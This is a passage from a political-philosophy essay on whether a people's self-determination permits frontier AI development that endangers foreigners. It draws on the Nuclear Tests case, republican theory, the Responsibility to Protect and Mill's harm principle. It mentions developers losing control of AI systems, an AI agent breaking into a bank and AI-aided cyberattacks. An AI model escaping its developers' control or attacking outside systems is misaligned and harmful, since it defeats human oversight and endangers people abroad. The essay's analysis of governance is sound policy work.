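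Zhang and Chen offer a way to reconcile the two demands. They argue that sovereignty includes supremacy at home and independence abroad, and that a state needs a voice in international rules because otherwise a few countries will monopolise the standards everyone has to live under. This argument is reasonable, but it has an implication that defenders of national AI development would not want. If a technical standard written in another country can erode a people's independence, so can a dangerous system built there. A government that accepts this can still claim a right to develop AI, but it can no longer treat the work of its laboratories as a purely domestic matter.

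## Self-determination for the peoples exposed to the risk

Barbadians are a people too, with the same right as Americans to choose their own institutions and policies. Whether to accept a small chance of ruin in return for possible benefits is among the most important decisions a country could make. If a company in California exposes Barbados to that chance without asking, it makes the decision for Barbadians, so the self-determination argument used to defend AI development also counts against it.

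Unlike the all-affected principle, this argument starts from the defence's first premise, that each people governs itself. Stilz and others who deny that affected people are owed a vote therefore still have to answer it. But the argument needs an account of when one people's choice takes a decision away from another people. For example, a rise in American interest rates can wreck a foreign government's budget, but hardly anyone would say that Americans were ruling that country.

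### Fallout over Australia

In 1966 France began testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and winds carried some of the fallout to Australia. On 9 May 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. New Zealand brought a parallel case.

Australia argued that it alone could decide whether its people were exposed to radiation from artificial sources. On this argument, France wronged Australians by deciding for them, so Australia did not have to prove that anyone would fall ill. The British nuclear tests on Australian soil in the 1950s were consistent with this claim because the Australian government had agreed to them. But the states that claimed the right did not always speak for the people most exposed. The Aboriginal people living near the British test sites had not agreed to the tests, and the Polynesians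 living closest to the French explosions were not a party to either case.

France replied by letter on 16 May that it would not appear and that the Court was "manifestly not competent" (International Court of Justice, 1974). France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except over activities connected with national defence. It also argued that the deposits were negligible and posed no health risk to Australians, according to Quimbee's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, a summary for law students. The argument about health risk did not address Australia's main complaint, which was about who decides.

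The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) summarises an interim order that the judges approved by 8 votes to 6 on 22 June. The order required France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the final decision. The majority reasoned that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage, though it had not found that the fallout had injured anyone.

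Forster, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Forster (translation)*, objected that the Court had entered an area France had placed out of bounds, and that it needed to be certain of its jurisdiction first. Ignacio-Pinto (1973), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto (translation)*, pointed out that Australia could invoke sovereignty over its territory, but France was also invoking sovereignty over its own. He asked whether the mere expression of Australia's will could deprive France of its sovereign right.

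The Court never answered him. France kept testing, and in 1974 its president and ministers announced that the atmospheric tests would end after that summer's series. In December the Court held, by 9 votes to 6, that these public statements legally bound France, so Australia had obtained what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its own case, and the Court refused because the original dispute had concerned atmospheric tests.

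### From fallout to a chance of catastrophe

Australian scientists could collect and measure the fallout, so the two governments disagreed only about its effects and the law. A frontier AI system deposits nothing in Barbados unless something goes wrong. Australia's complaint about exposure therefore has a counterpart for most AI risk, but its complaint that foreign material had entered its territory does not.

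Barbados has the stronger case on the size of the harm. France insisted that its fallout was harmless, whereas the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that their technology could endanger everyone. But Barbados's case is weaker on whether there is any harm at all. If the feared catastrophe was never possible, the only harm a developer has done to Barbadians is to worry them. There is also no agreed way to find out whether it was possible, because experts disagree enormously about the chance of losing control of AI.

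The reasoning behind the interim order looks the most useful for outsiders, because it required only that irreparable damage be possible. But an interim order is meant to keep things as they are while a court gathers evidence. With AI, the only conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself, so a pause on those terms could last indefinitely. Barbados would also need the consent of any state it sued, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

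### Interference and domination

In *Self-determination as non-domination*, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) criticises the usual model of self-determination as non-interference, in which a people controls a sphere over which others have no authority. Under that model, Barbados has no complaint until a foreign system fails. Young argues that a strong neighbour can respect the boundary and still dominate a weaker people by setting the conditions under which that people has to act. Her example is the United States and Mexico. The US government seldom interferes in Mexico's internal processes, but American public and private decisions constantly narrow what Mexicans can do.

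Young took indigenous peoples as the normal case of self-determination. Few of them want a state of their own, and most live dispersed among people they could never fully separate from. They need control over land and resources, and a way to regulate relations with neighbours they did not choose. For a people in that position, self-determination means non-domination, and a people is dominated if others have the power to interfere with it at will, even if they never use that power.

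Young kept a presumption against interference but gave peoples a duty to outsiders, who may claim a right to negotiate "about the terms of their relations and the actions that may harm them" if they believe that a people's actions harm them. She thought peoples in such relations should join a body in which they have equal status, to settle disputes and decide when intervention is justified. Poor or weak members should receive enough support to negotiate effectively. Young called this arrangement federalism, though she wanted members to deal with one another directly on many matters rather than always through a centre. She sketched how dispersed Israeli and Palestinian communities might live under it.

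For AI, this would mean a body in which Barbados and the United States sat as equals, and money for Barbados to hire people who can evaluate a model. It goes further than the commission Stilz favours, because the exposed peoples would take part in the decisions and not only be heard. It would not give them a veto, because a right to negotiate doesn't include a right to refuse.

Young based her argument mainly on peoples who live side by side and share water, weather and jobs. Barbados and California share much less, so her reasoning would not support a general federation between them. But it does support joint rules on the one matter where Californians may be able to endanger Barbadians, even if Barbados never chose to deal with them.

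### Liberties that every people can hold at once

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination more narrowly than Young. He says one party dominates another when it can intentionally interfere in the other's choices without the other's permission or control. The idea comes from republicanism, a tradition going back to Rome, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the kindness could end. On this view, a free person can look others in the eye without fear or deference. Pettit's equivalent for countries is the "straight-talk test", which they pass if their representatives can deal frankly with one another, none as a master or a supplicant. A government that depends on a foreign AI model, and knows that Washington could cut off access overnight, would find that test hard to pass.

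A company that risks losing control of its AI system does not, by that alone, dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because an accident is not intentional interference. Pettit covers accidental harm elsewhere in his theory, where he says that each people should have a set of "sovereign liberties", protected choices with which no foreign power may interfere. All peoples must be able to make these choices at the same time. The liberties exclude military or economic interference with others and "one-sidedly contributing to global bads". His examples of such bads are harmful climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Dangerous AI development is quite similar to the misuse of antibiotics, because whoever does it gets the benefit and everyone bears the added danger.

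Pettit assumes states will survive, since none has a reason to abolish itself, and he does not call for a world government. He wants states to agree on the list of sovereign liberties, back it with an effective system of international law, and restrain multinational companies. Weak states may need to band together against strong ones, which can gain undue influence over international bodies. Within these limits, as on Stilz's view, a people may do as it likes, which protects ordinary AI projects but not ones that seriously endanger others.

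Pettit is concerned with peoples who control their own governments, and he thinks dominating a state does harm only through its effect on citizens. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges his view that only representative states can claim non-domination internationally. This challenge matters for AI because many of the people at risk live under dictators. They have as good a claim as anyone not to be endangered, even though a dictator may have a poor claim to speak for them in negotiations.

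### Companies that can leave

The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni worry less about one state commanding another than about forces that weaken states' power to govern. *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni 2024) restates the view they set out together in 2016. On this view, a corporation that can relocate can press governments to keep labour standards low, often without making a threat, because governments anticipate what it might do. Citizens still vote but lose control of what their state decides.

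AI companies could have the same effect on safety rules. If American legislators weaken a testing requirement because they expect developers to move abroad, the American people have lost some control over AI even though no foreign government has claimed a say. An international minimum standard would restore that control.

Laborde and Ronzoni propose more demanding institutions than Pettit does. According to *Taking back control* (Jubb, 2023), these include authoritative international bodies that bind states to extensive regulation, as well as redistribution and organised counter-power against dominant actors. The purpose is still to protect each people's control of its own institutions. Ronzoni calls the result a "demoicracy", in which several peoples govern together on what they need for their joint freedom without merging into one. Republicans such as José Luis Martí go further and want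 a decentralised global republic.

Jubb shares the sovereigntists' worry that moving authority to such bodies takes it away from voters. He draws on the political scientist Peter Mair's account of the European Union, in which national politicians handed decisions upwards, voters lost interest, and politicians then handed over still more. Ronzoni (2017) had acknowledged much of this difficulty in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, which finds that republicans want to avoid concentrated power, bring private power under public control, and keep citizens vigilant, and that these aims often conflict. An agency strong enough to stop an AI company is itself a concentration of power, and few citizens anywhere would be watching it.

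Tóth (2025) argues in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory* that the whole debate puts too much weight on non-domination. Republicans have traditionally believed that free institutions last only where citizens are virtuous and patriotic, which favours keeping the states that already have such loyalty. This is a good reason to leave most of politics with states, but Barbadians' patriotism would not enable them to do anything about a failure in a Californian data centre.

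### When AI works as intended

Outsiders also have reason to fear a system that works as intended. A state that alone possessed very powerful AI might use it to design new weapons, disable other countries' infrastructure or manipulate their politics. In the extreme case, which strategists call a *decisive strategic advantage*, the state could secure whatever outcome it preferred and keep that position indefinitely. This would be domination as Pettit defines it, even if the state never used its power.

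In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, a threat they call "trampling". They stress that the advantage needed for trampling may be technically impossible, but worry that adversaries who believe in it might attack first.

The United States could easily make this promise, but it would be hard to believe for two reasons. First, how the country behaves while rivals can still punish it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Second, the people in charge may change, or may want different things once dominance is within reach.

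Most familiar signals of good faith fail for these reasons. If the United States spent a large sum purely to prove its good intentions, an aggressive government would gladly spend as much, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. Public promises are slightly more credible, since breaking them damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest see more hope in escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. However, the assets would have to be worth more than an aggressive government expected to gain from world dominance.

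The United States could instead make itself unable to trample on other countries' sovereignty, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it even when their operators insist. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A modest version would add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. A complete version would be harder, because developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a harmless-looking research system might invent a technology that the military could use. Each model would also have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped to build. Foreign governments would need proof that all this had been done and that no secret system existed, while American companies would be trying to keep their methods from them.

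Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to trample them. Several imperfect measures together might then reassure these adversaries enough to prevent a war.

That would be valuable, but self-determination requires more, because a people that trusts a stronger state's good intentions still depends on them. Pettit counts deterrents and obstacles as protection when they come from public laws and norms, so escrow would reduce domination only if somebody other than the United States controlled the assets. Another modest tool comes from the Nuclear Tests judgment, in which the Court held that France's public statements were legally binding. A clear American pledge might bind the United States in the same way, although a state with a decisive advantage could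 ignore the Court, as France had ignored the interim order.

Patell and Guest also justify restraint because it would help the United States avoid a war. That argument supports reassuring China but not Barbados, which cannot start a war. If the reason for restraint is self-determination, both countries have the same claim to reassurance.

### A veto for everyone or immunity for everyone

Ignacio-Pinto's question arises again once every people has the same right. If each exposed people may veto a project, development requires unanimous consent. If each of the other 192 UN members independently approved 99 out of 100 American AI projects, only about one project in seven would have the approval of them all. Any government could also withhold its consent until it received money or votes on an unrelated matter. That is arbitrary power over Americans, so a republican has as much reason as an AI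 company to reject universal vetoes.

Immunity for every developer is no better. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent, and nobody outside their countries could do anything about it.

One answer is that self-determination protects each people from having serious risks imposed on it but gives it no control over others' choices. Pettit's requirement that everyone be able to hold the same liberties at once supports this. All peoples can be both free from serious danger imposed by others and free to develop any AI that does not impose it. But they cannot all be free to develop AI as they wish if each can also stop the others. So the two sides' claims are less symmetrical than they look. If Americans build safe systems and Barbadians insist only on safety, both peoples remain free to run their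 own countries.

The proposal works well for fallout. Australia would be entitled to keep the dose below a dangerous level, but not to decide whether France had nuclear weapons. The proposal also explains why a rise in American interest rates does not normally violate another people's self-determination, since that people can usually adjust and go on governing itself.

When the chance of catastrophe is disputed, a people's protection depends on how much risk counts as serious. That limit cannot be zero, because power stations and research on viruses endanger neighbours too. If the country developing AI set the limit alone, Barbadians would be safe only for as long as Washington chose, which is the dependence that Young and Pettit object to. A people therefore needs some influence over the limit for its protection to be reliable.

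Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds. He criticises Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and restrict its adversaries' access to advanced chips, because a pathogen designed with AI would not spare countries outside the coalition. He wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing standards, since many have weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure. He also argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that others wrote.

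So the way out has to give up part of its second half. Outsiders would have no control over which systems a people builds within the limit, but they would help set the limit, which would bind them too. A large majority of states could set it, so that no single government could block everything or sell its vote. To keep a timid majority from banning AI altogether, the rule could forbid any country to demand lower risks from foreign AI than it lets its own dangerous industries impose on neighbours. A strict defender of self-determination would reject this arrangement because it still gives outsiders a say, but would then have to explain how Barbadians decide their own fate when Americans alone decide how much danger Barbadians live in.

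AI that could let one state overpower the others is a much harder case for the proposal. No people has a right to weak neighbours, and a rule against *using* AI to conquer would normally be enough, but nobody could enforce that rule once a state had a decisive advantage. Protection would have to come earlier, through limits on what the state may build or guarantees that others could check before the system was built. This would be true even if the system itself were perfectly safe. Protecting outsiders from this threat therefore means controlling some of the choices that the country developing the AI most wants to keep for itself.

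## Sovereignty as responsibility towards outsiders

Governments that refuse outside control over AI often appeal to sovereignty. Since the 1990s some diplomats and lawyers have argued that sovereign authority carries duties, and that a state that neglects them weakens its claim to be left alone. The best-known version of this view concerns what a state owes its own people. Extending it to foreigners whom a state's AI companies endanger requires a further argument.

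### From displaced people to four crimes

Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, became the UN Secretary-General's representative on internally displaced persons in 1992. Internally displaced people have fled their homes but not their country, so they still live under the government that failed to protect them. Some governments cited sovereignty to block foreign aid to them. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) replied that sovereignty no longer protects a state against interference. They described it as a responsibility for which a government answers both to its own people and to outsiders. Deng explained elsewhere that governments must answer to outsiders because displaced people are too weak to hold them to account, and only other states have the leverage to do it for them.

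A commission sponsored by Canada developed the idea in a 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*. Each state has the first responsibility for its population. If war, repression or state collapse is causing people serious harm, and their government cannot or will not stop it, the responsibility passes to the international community.

At the 2005 World Summit, governments accepted a narrower version that covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. States may help one another prevent these crimes by peaceful means, but collective action, including military force as a last resort, has to go through the Security Council. The commission had written more broadly of man-made catastrophes, as the American legal philosopher David Luban (2018) notes in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*.

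Governments have kept to the narrow list. When Myanmar refused foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, France asked the Security Council to force Myanmar to let the aid in. China, Russia and South Africa led the opposition, arguing that this would violate Myanmar's sovereignty over an internal matter.

The doctrine therefore gives Barbados almost nothing to use against an American AI company. It would apply if a government used AI to commit one of the four crimes against its own people, but an accident is not one of them. Even the commission's broader wording concerns the danger to people inside the country. Human rights law may be a better basis for duties about accidents. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that the European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect lives from natural disasters, so it might not matter that nobody intended the harm.

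Outsiders can argue by analogy with the doctrine that if sovereignty depends on how a state treats its citizens, it might also depend on how the state treats its neighbours. At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting on refugees, a speaker credited Deng and his colleague Roberta Cohen with the original idea and said that states have obligations to both groups. The speaker said that a state's sovereignty gets "dialed back" when it does not meet these obligations.

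The analogy is imperfect because Barbados would be acting for itself, while a foreign government that protects displaced people is acting for others. Self-protection is easier to justify than a rescue, but Barbados would be a less neutral judge of whether the other state has failed.

### A duty to prevent

In *A Duty to Prevent*, the American foreign-policy scholars Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) extended the doctrine to dangers that governments pose to outsiders. Writing within a year of the American invasion of Iraq, they proposed that states have a collective duty to stop governments with no internal checks on their power from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In an open society, critics can expose a dangerous programme and a new government can end it, but outsiders may learn too late what a closed society is doing. They wanted suspected governments to bear the burden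 of proof, and recommended early measures short of force, such as security guarantees, financial penalties, inspections and the interception of shipments.

As written, the duty would apply to neither of the main AI powers. The United States is excluded because it has internal checks. China's rulers face far fewer, but Feinstein and Slaughter said the duty applied to Kim Jong Il's North Korea and not to China, even under Mao, because it had to be limited to cases where it could do some good.

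The reasoning behind the duty is more useful for AI than the list of countries. Feinstein and Slaughter worried about programmes that outsiders could not see, and a company in California can keep its training runs almost as private as one in Hangzhou. A free press may eventually expose a reckless laboratory, but foreigners need somebody independent to examine a system before it causes harm. If the duty were extended to AI in this way, it would depend on whether outsiders can check what a developer is doing, and much less on elections.

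Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired the 2001 commission, would probably prefer that version. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) argued against Feinstein and Slaughter that law should judge governments by what they do rather than what they are, with the same rules for Norway and North Korea. He was a little unfair to them, quoting them as saying that Saddam Hussein's power, past and intentions were enough to warrant intervention, when their sentence described what the United States could *not* argue under existing law. But his objection still applies, because they did want the law to give more weight to the nature of a regime.

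Evans also offered a rule of thumb that coercion needs more international support when the threat is less imminent and the evidence for it is weaker. Since the danger from AI is so disputed, coercing an AI power would by this rule need very wide support, though asking it for information would not.

### Trustees who keep the decision

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compares the world to a crowded high-rise shared by two hundred families. States used to resemble large estates separated by rivers or deserts, and an owner could ignore the neighbours. Now a government's ordinary decisions change the lives of people far away, so he argues that it should act as a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens, holding power on behalf of both and accounting to both for its use.

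Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for this:

- Peoples lose control of their own lives when each decides alone about matters that affect the others, so self-determination itself calls for some regard for outsiders.
- Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the people it excludes an explanation.

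The last ground suits land and oil better than software, but the other two apply to AI directly.

From these grounds Benvenisti derives minimal duties. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes policy, let the people it affects speak in its decision-making, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. It may still favour its own citizens, and it makes the final decision. Foreigners thus get more than what Stilz calls substantive justification, since the state must hear them as well as weigh their interests, but they don't get a vote or a veto. The duties hold whether or not other states observe them and, as Benvenisti (2011) had already argued, even where no treaty requires them.

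How much this requires of an AI power depends on whether states must bear costs to help outsiders. Luban reads Benvenisti as covering only cases where a state can help at no cost to itself. If Luban is right, the theory would rarely require a government to delay a valuable AI system. But Benvenisti's summary adds that states may have to bear costs "in cases of catastrophes". He may have been thinking mainly of help for foreigners after a disaster, but it would be odd if a state had to pay to rescue them from an earthquake yet could expose them to a catastrophe of its own making to save money. The summary leaves open the harder question of how likely a catastrophe must be before a state has to bear costs to prevent it.

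A government might also try to escape these duties by not regulating AI, since it would then have no decision to consult anyone about. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, covers this case by asking what states owe to people affected by their omissions as well as their acts. If Congress leaves AI companies unregulated, that is also a policy, and foreigners should have a chance to comment on it.

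The trustee idea has some support in law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. However, the Court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and the opinion concerns greenhouse gases, so its relevance to AI is open to argument.

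### What a frontier state would owe

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 22 September 2026 that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, Xinhua reported. He also called for a multilateral framework to manage them. The United States and China could share this information only with each other, which would leave Barbados no better informed. Benvenisti, however, holds that a state is accountable to everyone it may affect.

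Benvenisti and Deng were not writing about AI. If their reasoning is extended to a state that hosts frontier developers, it yields roughly five duties:

1. The state assesses what a new system could do to people abroad as well as at home, before the developer releases it and, for the most dangerous work, before training begins.
2. It discloses the results, leaving out details that would help criminals or let a competitor copy the system. The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty among European and Central Asian countries, already requires its members to give information to one another's citizens, as Luban notes.
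3. It reports serious incidents to the governments they may affect, quickly enough for those governments to react. States accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl.
4. It listens to foreign governments and citizens before it decides. American agencies already accept comments from foreigners on many proposed regulations, so this would not need much new machinery.
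5. It gives reasons afterwards, including how it weighed the danger to foreigners. It may reply that the benefits to its own people mattered more, but it has to say so publicly.

Reporting incidents may be the most valuable of these duties to a small country. Barbados cannot test a frontier model itself, but with a day's warning it could disconnect its banks from a compromised system. Disclosure is the most burdensome for the developer's country, because safety information and trade secrets often overlap.

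All five duties leave the decision with the country developing the AI, so they offer outsiders limited protection. A government in an AI race could publish its assessment, hear every objection, explain its decision and still approve a reckless project. Benvenisti expects that hearing outsiders will lead to better-informed and fairer decisions. This is plausible when a government has overlooked something, but much less so when it understands the danger and has decided that foreigners should bear it. Outsiders would then have to rely on the government's further duty to make sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe.

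### When a state fails in its duties

Under the Responsibility to Protect, action against a state that fails its people goes through the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Deng's remedy for victims without leverage was to find outsiders who had it, which is far harder when the one at fault is one of the two strongest states.

Luban suggests a milder consequence. A government that abuses its people still governs a state, and the UN Charter still protects that state from invasion. But the government can no longer invoke sovereignty against lesser pressure, such as "outcasting", in which other countries exclude a rule-breaker from the benefits of cooperation. Likewise, an AI power that concealed a serious incident would keep its territory and its right to make its own laws, but it could not dismiss foreign complaints by calling its laboratories a domestic matter.

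Failure would also damage the fifth premise of the self-determination defence, insofar as that premise relies on outsiders having adequate protection without a vote. If a government refuses to assess its systems or hides the results, nobody abroad can confirm that they have this protection. Foreigners could then reasonably presume that the danger was serious until the government showed otherwise. The burden of proof comes from Feinstein and Slaughter, but here a government would incur it by secrecy and could remove it by opening its records.

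A state may forfeit its right to decide alone without giving every offended government a vote. But a state that persistently ignored duties meant to make a foreign vote unnecessary would be in a poor position to argue against one.

### Pretexts, double standards and Libya

Powerful states have often claimed to act for humanity when they were acting for themselves. Benvenisti concedes that colonial powers called themselves trustees for the peoples they ruled, and that the 1885 conference on dividing up Africa professed concern for Africans' well-being. He keeps the word "trustee" partly because this history gives people good reason to suspect a trustee and demand an account. Unlike colonial rule, the duties he proposes give a powerful state no authority over anyone else's territory, and they require it to include foreigners in its hearings.

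With AI, the abuse is more likely to be commercial. A leading country could demand that a rival disclose its methods in order to copy them, or use safety duties for the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister feared. Disclosing the secrets to an independent body would reduce the risk of copying, and duties that grew with a system's capability would reduce the risk of gatekeeping.

Selective enforcement is harder to prevent. *What if states don't listen?*, an essay from the effective altruism community, extends the Responsibility to Protect to risks of human extinction and mentions a state that invests in dangerous AI research as a hypothetical case. To the objection that great powers would ignore the rules, it replies that the United States has lost nearly half its cases at the World Trade Organization and that states generally respect the rulings. That example is weaker now because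 the United States blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. The essay also argues that stopping only some dangerous projects, even if they were all in poor countries, would be better than stopping none. This argument is stronger for a deadly virus, which could escape from a laboratory anywhere, than for frontier AI, where enforcement that reached only weak states would miss most of the danger.

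Libya did more than any other case to make governments distrust the Responsibility to Protect. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi that October. Russia and China, which had abstained in the vote, complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to change a government, and they became much more reluctant to approve action in Syria. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and North Korea concluded that disarming had left Gaddafi exposed.

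An AI power might similarly fear that information it disclosed for safety reasons would help an enemy. Libya is therefore a reason to settle in advance what other states may do with the information they receive. It is not a direct objection to the five duties, because none of them authorises force, which needs a separate justification. After the Libyan war, Brazil proposed that the Security Council monitor how states carry out mandates to use force, and an agreement on AI could include a similar check on how governments use each other's disclosures.

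Someone must also judge whether a state has met its duties. For decisions about force, Feinstein and Slaughter preferred the Security Council, then the regional organisation closest to the threat, then another body such as NATO, and finally a coalition or a single state. Evans replied that regional bodies should always have the Council's support, even if only afterwards. After the invasion of Iraq, *The duty to prevent*, an article on Slaughter's university website, acknowledged that no weapons of mass destruction had been found and compared a lawful intervention to a police search, which needs a warrant first.

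The duties about information need a judge less often, because anyone can see whether a government has published an assessment or answered a submission from Barbados. But only people with access to the AI system can tell whether the assessment is honest, and for now the developer and its government decide who gets that access.

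## Which effects of AI development stay within a country's borders

Stilz, Pettit and Ball disagree about international institutions, but all three would let a people decide alone about AI that does not seriously endanger anyone else. How much each people could decide alone depends on which effects of AI reach outsiders, and this is the first point on which defenders and critics of the self-determination argument disagree.

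### Mill's line, drawn around a nation

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He knew that almost everything a person does affects someone else. If a man drinks until he cannot support his children, Mill would let society punish him for neglecting them, but not for drinking. Society may interfere once conduct brings "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to somebody else.

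Mill also applied the idea to a community. Mormons in Utah practised polygamy, which he disliked, and one writer had proposed a campaign to civilise them. Mill answered that nobody could rightly stop them from living under their own laws, provided that they attacked no other nation and let dissatisfied members leave. (He was less generous to colonised peoples. He excluded what he called backward societies from his principle, and he spent his career at the East India Company.)

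Someone who takes up free climbing has agreed to the risk, but a nation's members rarely all agree to anything. If a data centre raises power prices in Virginia, a household that opposed it has a real complaint, which American politics should settle. Calling an effect "internal" therefore means only that outsiders have no complaint of their own, not that everyone in the country consented.

Mill's line between acts that affect only oneself and acts that affect others is also harder to apply to nations than to people, because nations are much bigger. A large country can hardly change its taxes or its diet without affecting foreigners, so a strict version of the line would leave it almost nothing to decide alone. A workable version has to count only serious effects, for example by using the legal test of significant harm.

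### Harm, risk and mere effect

Mill thought that people who lose a fair competition have no right to complain, and that society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. An Indian call centre that loses its clients to an American AI model is in much the same position as Stilz's textbook sellers, and has suffered what can be called a mere effect. "Mere" describes the kind of complaint, however large the loss. Losing those clients could ruin a town, and may be a good reason for aid or for a fairer trade agreement.

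Lost access is usually a mere effect too. European users had no prior right to the Anthropic models they lost in June 2026. The European Commission's complaint was about fairness in trade: it warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). A hospital would come closer to having a complaint of harm if a supplier had encouraged it to depend on a model and then cut off its access without notice.

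An AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank plainly causes harm. Risk is harder to judge, because Mill wrote of a *definite* risk, and experts have no agreed estimate of the chance that developers will lose control of an AI system. "Definite" is better read as meaning that people can describe how the harm would happen and whom it would reach. If it meant that somebody had measured the risk, no new technology would qualify before its first disaster.

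Mill's treatment of poisons supports that reading. A shopkeeper cannot tell which buyer is a murderer, and most buyers have innocent uses for poison, so Mill opposed a ban but was willing to make the seller record each buyer's name and stated purpose. For Mill, an uncertain risk could justify a modest burden even where it did not justify prohibition.

### Sorting AI work by stage

AI can cross borders even when no company sells it abroad. The table separates the work before a model's release, the release itself, and open publication of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it.

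| Stage | Mostly internal | Mere effects abroad | Harm or risk abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Public funding, scientific careers | Foreign laboratories fall behind | Findings that help whoever holds them attack others |
| Training | Power prices, noise, use of land and water | Dearer chips | Loss of control; theft of a dangerous model |
| Internal use and testing | Staffing, local labour rules | Foreign competitors fall behind | Intrusions into outside computers; loss of control; a hidden military advantage |
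| Release as a service | School use, content rules for users at home | Lost jobs and markets; lost access | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by people using the model |
| Open publication of weights | Little, since people anywhere can copy the model | Foreign companies lose customers to a free product | The same misuse, with no way to withdraw the model |

Much of what legislatures debate about AI affects only their own country. Whether Texan children use chatbots in class, for example, does not concern Norway. But some domestic effects cross borders. A data centre that burns gas adds to climate change, and electricity price rises can spread between countries that share a grid.

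There is already evidence of misuse after release. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that in May 2026 Google stopped an attempted attack that relied on a software exploit developed with AI. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cheaper and more sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some signatories sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the warning, but they were also describing a danger to which their own products contribute.

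A company that runs its model as a service can record who uses it, much as Mill wanted sellers of poison to record their buyers, and can cut off a customer who abuses it. It can do neither once it publishes the weights. Publication also has a large benefit, because it lets poorer countries adapt a model without depending on a foreign supplier. But if a model could help somebody start an epidemic, publishing its weights is probably the hardest choice to defend as a domestic matter, because nobody can reverse it.

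### Who would bear a catastrophe

If an AI catastrophe killed people in every country at the same rate, foreigners would make up (*N* − *n*)/*N* of the expected deaths, where *N* is the world's population and *n* is the population of the country running the project. This share doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is or how many people it would kill.

The UN projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026, including roughly 349 million people in the United States and 1.41 billion in China. Foreigners would therefore account for about 96 per cent of the expected deaths from an American project, about 83 per cent of those from a Chinese one, and over 99.99 per cent of those from one in Barbados. The share is higher for countries with smaller populations, and a high share does not show that a project is dangerous.

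The American figure does not depend much on the assumption that everyone is equally exposed. Americans would make up half the deaths only if each American were about 23 times as likely to die as each foreigner. For China, the ratio is about five. Foreigners could also be more likely to die, since poorer countries have weaker hospitals.

The share of a project's harm that falls within a country's borders affects its government's incentives. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1% of the world's population has an expected toll of 83,000 people, about 3,500 of them Americans. If the project would also produce medicines that saved 5,000 American lives, a US government that counted only its own citizens would approve it, even though the expected deaths worldwide are more than 16 times the lives saved.

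If the medicines reached everyone, they would save about 119,000 people worldwide at the same rate, and the project would become a good bet for humanity as a whole. Kratsios's promise that allies will share in the benefits of American technology is therefore relevant to whether a project is worth its risks. But sharing the benefits doesn't confine the risk to one country, and the people who gain from the medicines may not be those who would have refused the gamble.

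### The intrusions of 2026

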